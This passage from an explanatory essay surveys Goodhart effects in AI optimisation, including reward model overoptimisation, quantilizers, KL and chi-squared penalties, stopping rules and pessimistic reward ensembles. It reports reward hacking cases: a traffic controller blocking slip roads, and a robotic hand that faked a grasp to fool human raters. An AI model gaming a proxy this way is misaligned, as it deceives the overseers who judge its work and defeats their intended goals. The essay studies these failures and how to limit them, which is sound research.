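as long as the goal varies more than the error. With variances of 1 and 0.25, this is 80 per cent of the threshold if the two are independent and 68 per cent if their covariance is 0.4. The goal keeps rising either way. They call this the benign case, because the correlation within the selected group fades to zero without stopping the improvement.

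But light tails alone don't guarantee improvement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a reward that is exactly right for unusually good or bad answers and noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large upward errors, and selecting harder can't raise average quality above the middling range.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designer underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 algorithm settings, estimated and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The setting with the highest estimated satisfaction (61,099) produced an actual satisfaction of 986. The best setting would have produced 56,539.

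### How far can training go before quality falls?

Companies often train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with a high predicted score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this training goes too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people, so that they knew the "true" reward of every answer, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements.

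They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* from the original model. This takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and averages it over the new model's answers. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

- picking the best of *n* answers: *d*(α − β*d*);
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve is a parabola in the square root of the divergence, so if the true reward peaks at a divergence of 4, it returns to its starting value at 16. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

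Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, because training produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

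Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a given amount of data allows training to go. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons).

A designer with few comparisons should therefore stop optimising early, and collecting more data extends the limit only slowly. By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40 per cent.

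Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak reward, even when a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the formula's square root. The true reward was again a model, whose mistakes may differ from those of human judges.

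### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall of the true reward geometrically. It represents each policy as a point, based on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Training moves the policy along the proxy's arrow. If the angle between this arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90°, the true reward rises at first. Once the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can only slide along that side, which may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

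In a simplified example, a delivery robot travels at speed *x* on empty pavements and *y* on crowded ones, each between 0 and 1. Its reward is 2*x* + *y*, but the designer, who worries about pedestrians, values 2*x* − *y*. The directions in which the reward and the designer's value increase fastest, (2, 1) and (2, −1), are 53° apart. Training starts from a standstill and raises *x* twice as fast as *y* until *x* reaches 1 and *y* reaches one half. After that, only *y* can increase. As it goes from one half to 1, the reward rises from 2.5 to 3 but the designer's value falls from 1.5 to 1.

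Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the arrows. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below

sin θ × the length of the proxy's arrow.

For the robot, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit and the second only 1, so the rule stops training at the turn. If training follows a path of diminishing gains, this stopping point has the best worst case of any point on the path, over all true rewards within the angle.

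In small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall when it had the correct angle, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up this much because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise.

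### Drawing from trusted actions

A designer who knows nothing about the angle may still have a set of actions that she trusts on average. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to use them called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings and might crash the market in the process.

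A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as how often human traders make each trade. It ranks the trades by the proxy and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the baseline. If *q* is 0.1, no trade becomes more than ten times as likely as under the baseline. Suppose the proxy ignores a cost that is never negative and averages £2 per trade under the baseline. Under the quantilizer, that cost averages at most £20 per trade, whichever trades cause it.

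No other rule with this protection gets a higher proxy score. A rule that made some trade more than ten times as likely would exceed the £20 limit if that trade caused the entire cost.

Each row of the table of answers describes a quantilizer whose baseline is the language model's own output. With power-law errors, a *q* of one tenth gives an average quality of 0.91, while a *q* of one in a million gives 0.52. Picking the best of *n* answers offers the same protection as a *q* of 1/*n*, because it can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely as it is under the baseline. The best-of-*n* curves therefore also show how a method similar to the quantilizer performs as *n* grows and this limit loosens.

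*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilizers to a system that sees false rewards in some states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most 1 per cent of states show a false reward, and at least 10 per cent show a reward of 0.9 or more. If the system picks at random from these high-reward states, the chance that the reward it sees is false is at most a tenth, so its true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A system that looked for the highest reward could end up in a state with a false reward every time.

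The protection weakens over a series of decisions, because a system that can double the probability of an action at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence about 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to such sequences and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimisation.

### Penalties for leaving the baseline

When companies train a model on human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward for KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not give a higher true reward at any given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

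Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's chance of writing an answer that scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. Training could leave the model almost unchanged but make it write answers scoring above 10,000 one time in 1,000, which would raise the average score by about 10 or more. Those answers would be a billion times likelier than before, but the divergence would be only 0.02, because it is roughly the logarithm of a billion multiplied by their new probability of one in 1,000. If the model instead wrote answers scoring above a million one time in 10,000, the average score would rise by at least 100 and the divergence would be 0.003, but average quality would hardly change.

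If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the penalty works, and quality rises without limit as the designer relaxes it, provided quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for answers with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026 at a divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, but it suggests that heavy tails were not the main problem in these models. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw may instead come from errors that depend on quality.

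A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. This is harmless if extreme scores are always mistakes, but it would remove a trading system's incentive to avoid a catastrophic loss.

*Correlated Proxies* recommends a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence* instead. This averages how many times likelier each action has become, without taking logarithms, and subtracts 1. For the answers scoring above 10,000, the divergence is about a million, so the trick is no longer worthwhile.

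The penalty comes with a guarantee for any true reward whose correlation with the proxy is *r* under the baseline policy. With both rewards measured in their standard deviations under the baseline,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared)) ÷ *r*.

If *r* is 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 at a divergence of 1 must raise the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. At a divergence of 4, the same gain in the proxy does not guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

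The housing association could learn nothing about double booking from the perfect correlation between tickets and repairs, because the firm had never tried double booking. The theorem avoids this problem by covering only policies that stick to actions the baseline sometimes takes.

The divergence must also count how often the system reaches each situation, as well as what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that penalties on choices alone can't give a comparable guarantee in general. The true rewards in five test environments, where higher is better, were:

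| Environment | Baseline | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Without a penalty, the traffic system maximised average speed by blocking the slip roads, so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. The chi-squared penalty did best in every row, though only slightly for the language model. These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because they use whichever strength gave the best true reward, which a real designer couldn't observe.

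### Training for the worst of several rewards

A designer can also specify a set of rewards that might be right and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst case in that set. This is the closest counterpart to distributionally robust contracts. Karwowski and colleagues solve this problem for the set of all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. The best policy maximises the proxy minus a penalty on the part of its behaviour that does not point in the proxy's direction, and the penalty grows with tan θ. For the delivery robot, this again gives full speed on empty pavements and half speed on crowded ones.

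With language models, designers can train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. This score is too high only if every model overrates the answer. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such groups of models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, as one would expect if the models share mistakes. Banghua Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that when rewards are estimated from comparisons, training on the best-fitting reward can fail where training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour.

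The designer may also be uncertain about whose preferences count. Suppose 80 per cent of raters score answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.8, while the others score them at 0 and 0.7. A wins on average, by 0.80 to 0.78. If the second group could make up as much as 40 per cent of eventual users, A's worst-case average is 0.60 and B's is 0.76, so a cautious designer would choose B.

### When the trusted quantity is wrong

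Like the contract theorems, these methods need one quantity that the designer trusts, but they use it differently. Carroll's orchard owner relies on the grower's self-interest, so she can leave him free to find a better method than the one she knows. But the designer of an AI system restricts the system to behaviour close to the baseline, so she also gives up good strategies that the baseline rarely uses.

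The methods also differ in how badly they fail if the trusted quantity is wrong:

| Method | Trusted quantity | Example of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll's fixed share | One known method | It costs 30, not 25 | Guarantee falls from 25 to 20 |
| Contract for known averages | Average result of each action | Research yields 48, not 50 | Investor keeps 12, not 30 |
| Quantilizer | Average cost under the baseline | Cost is twice as high | Limit on cost doubles |
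| Stopping rule | Largest possible angle | Designer assumes 25°, not 53° | Robot trains on to full speed everywhere |
| Chi-squared penalty | Correlation under the baseline | It is 0.6, not 0.8 | Guaranteed gain falls from 0.375 to 0.17 |

The quantilizer fails gradually, but its baseline may be hard to justify. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted baseline distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. It also warns that reducing *q* seems to improve performance up to a point, then stops doing so, perhaps suddenly. And a quantilizer that builds a successor has no special reason to make it a quantilizer too.

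In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful. They consider it plausible that strong optimisation is harmful by default. The tail theorems don't establish this, because they show which errors would cause harm without showing that real rewards have them. But the table of answers supports the weaker claim that success under mild optimisation is poor evidence about strong optimisation.

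Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expert judgements, rather than taking it on trust, if experts can judge the true reward even at great expense. The sample should include behaviour from late in training, when the errors that matter are most likely to appear.

Another way to limit the damage is to keep collecting comparisons as the system changes, so that the reward model learns about the answers the system now gives. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the true reward. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first.

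New comparisons correct only the errors people notice. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without holding it. More feedback from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same trick.
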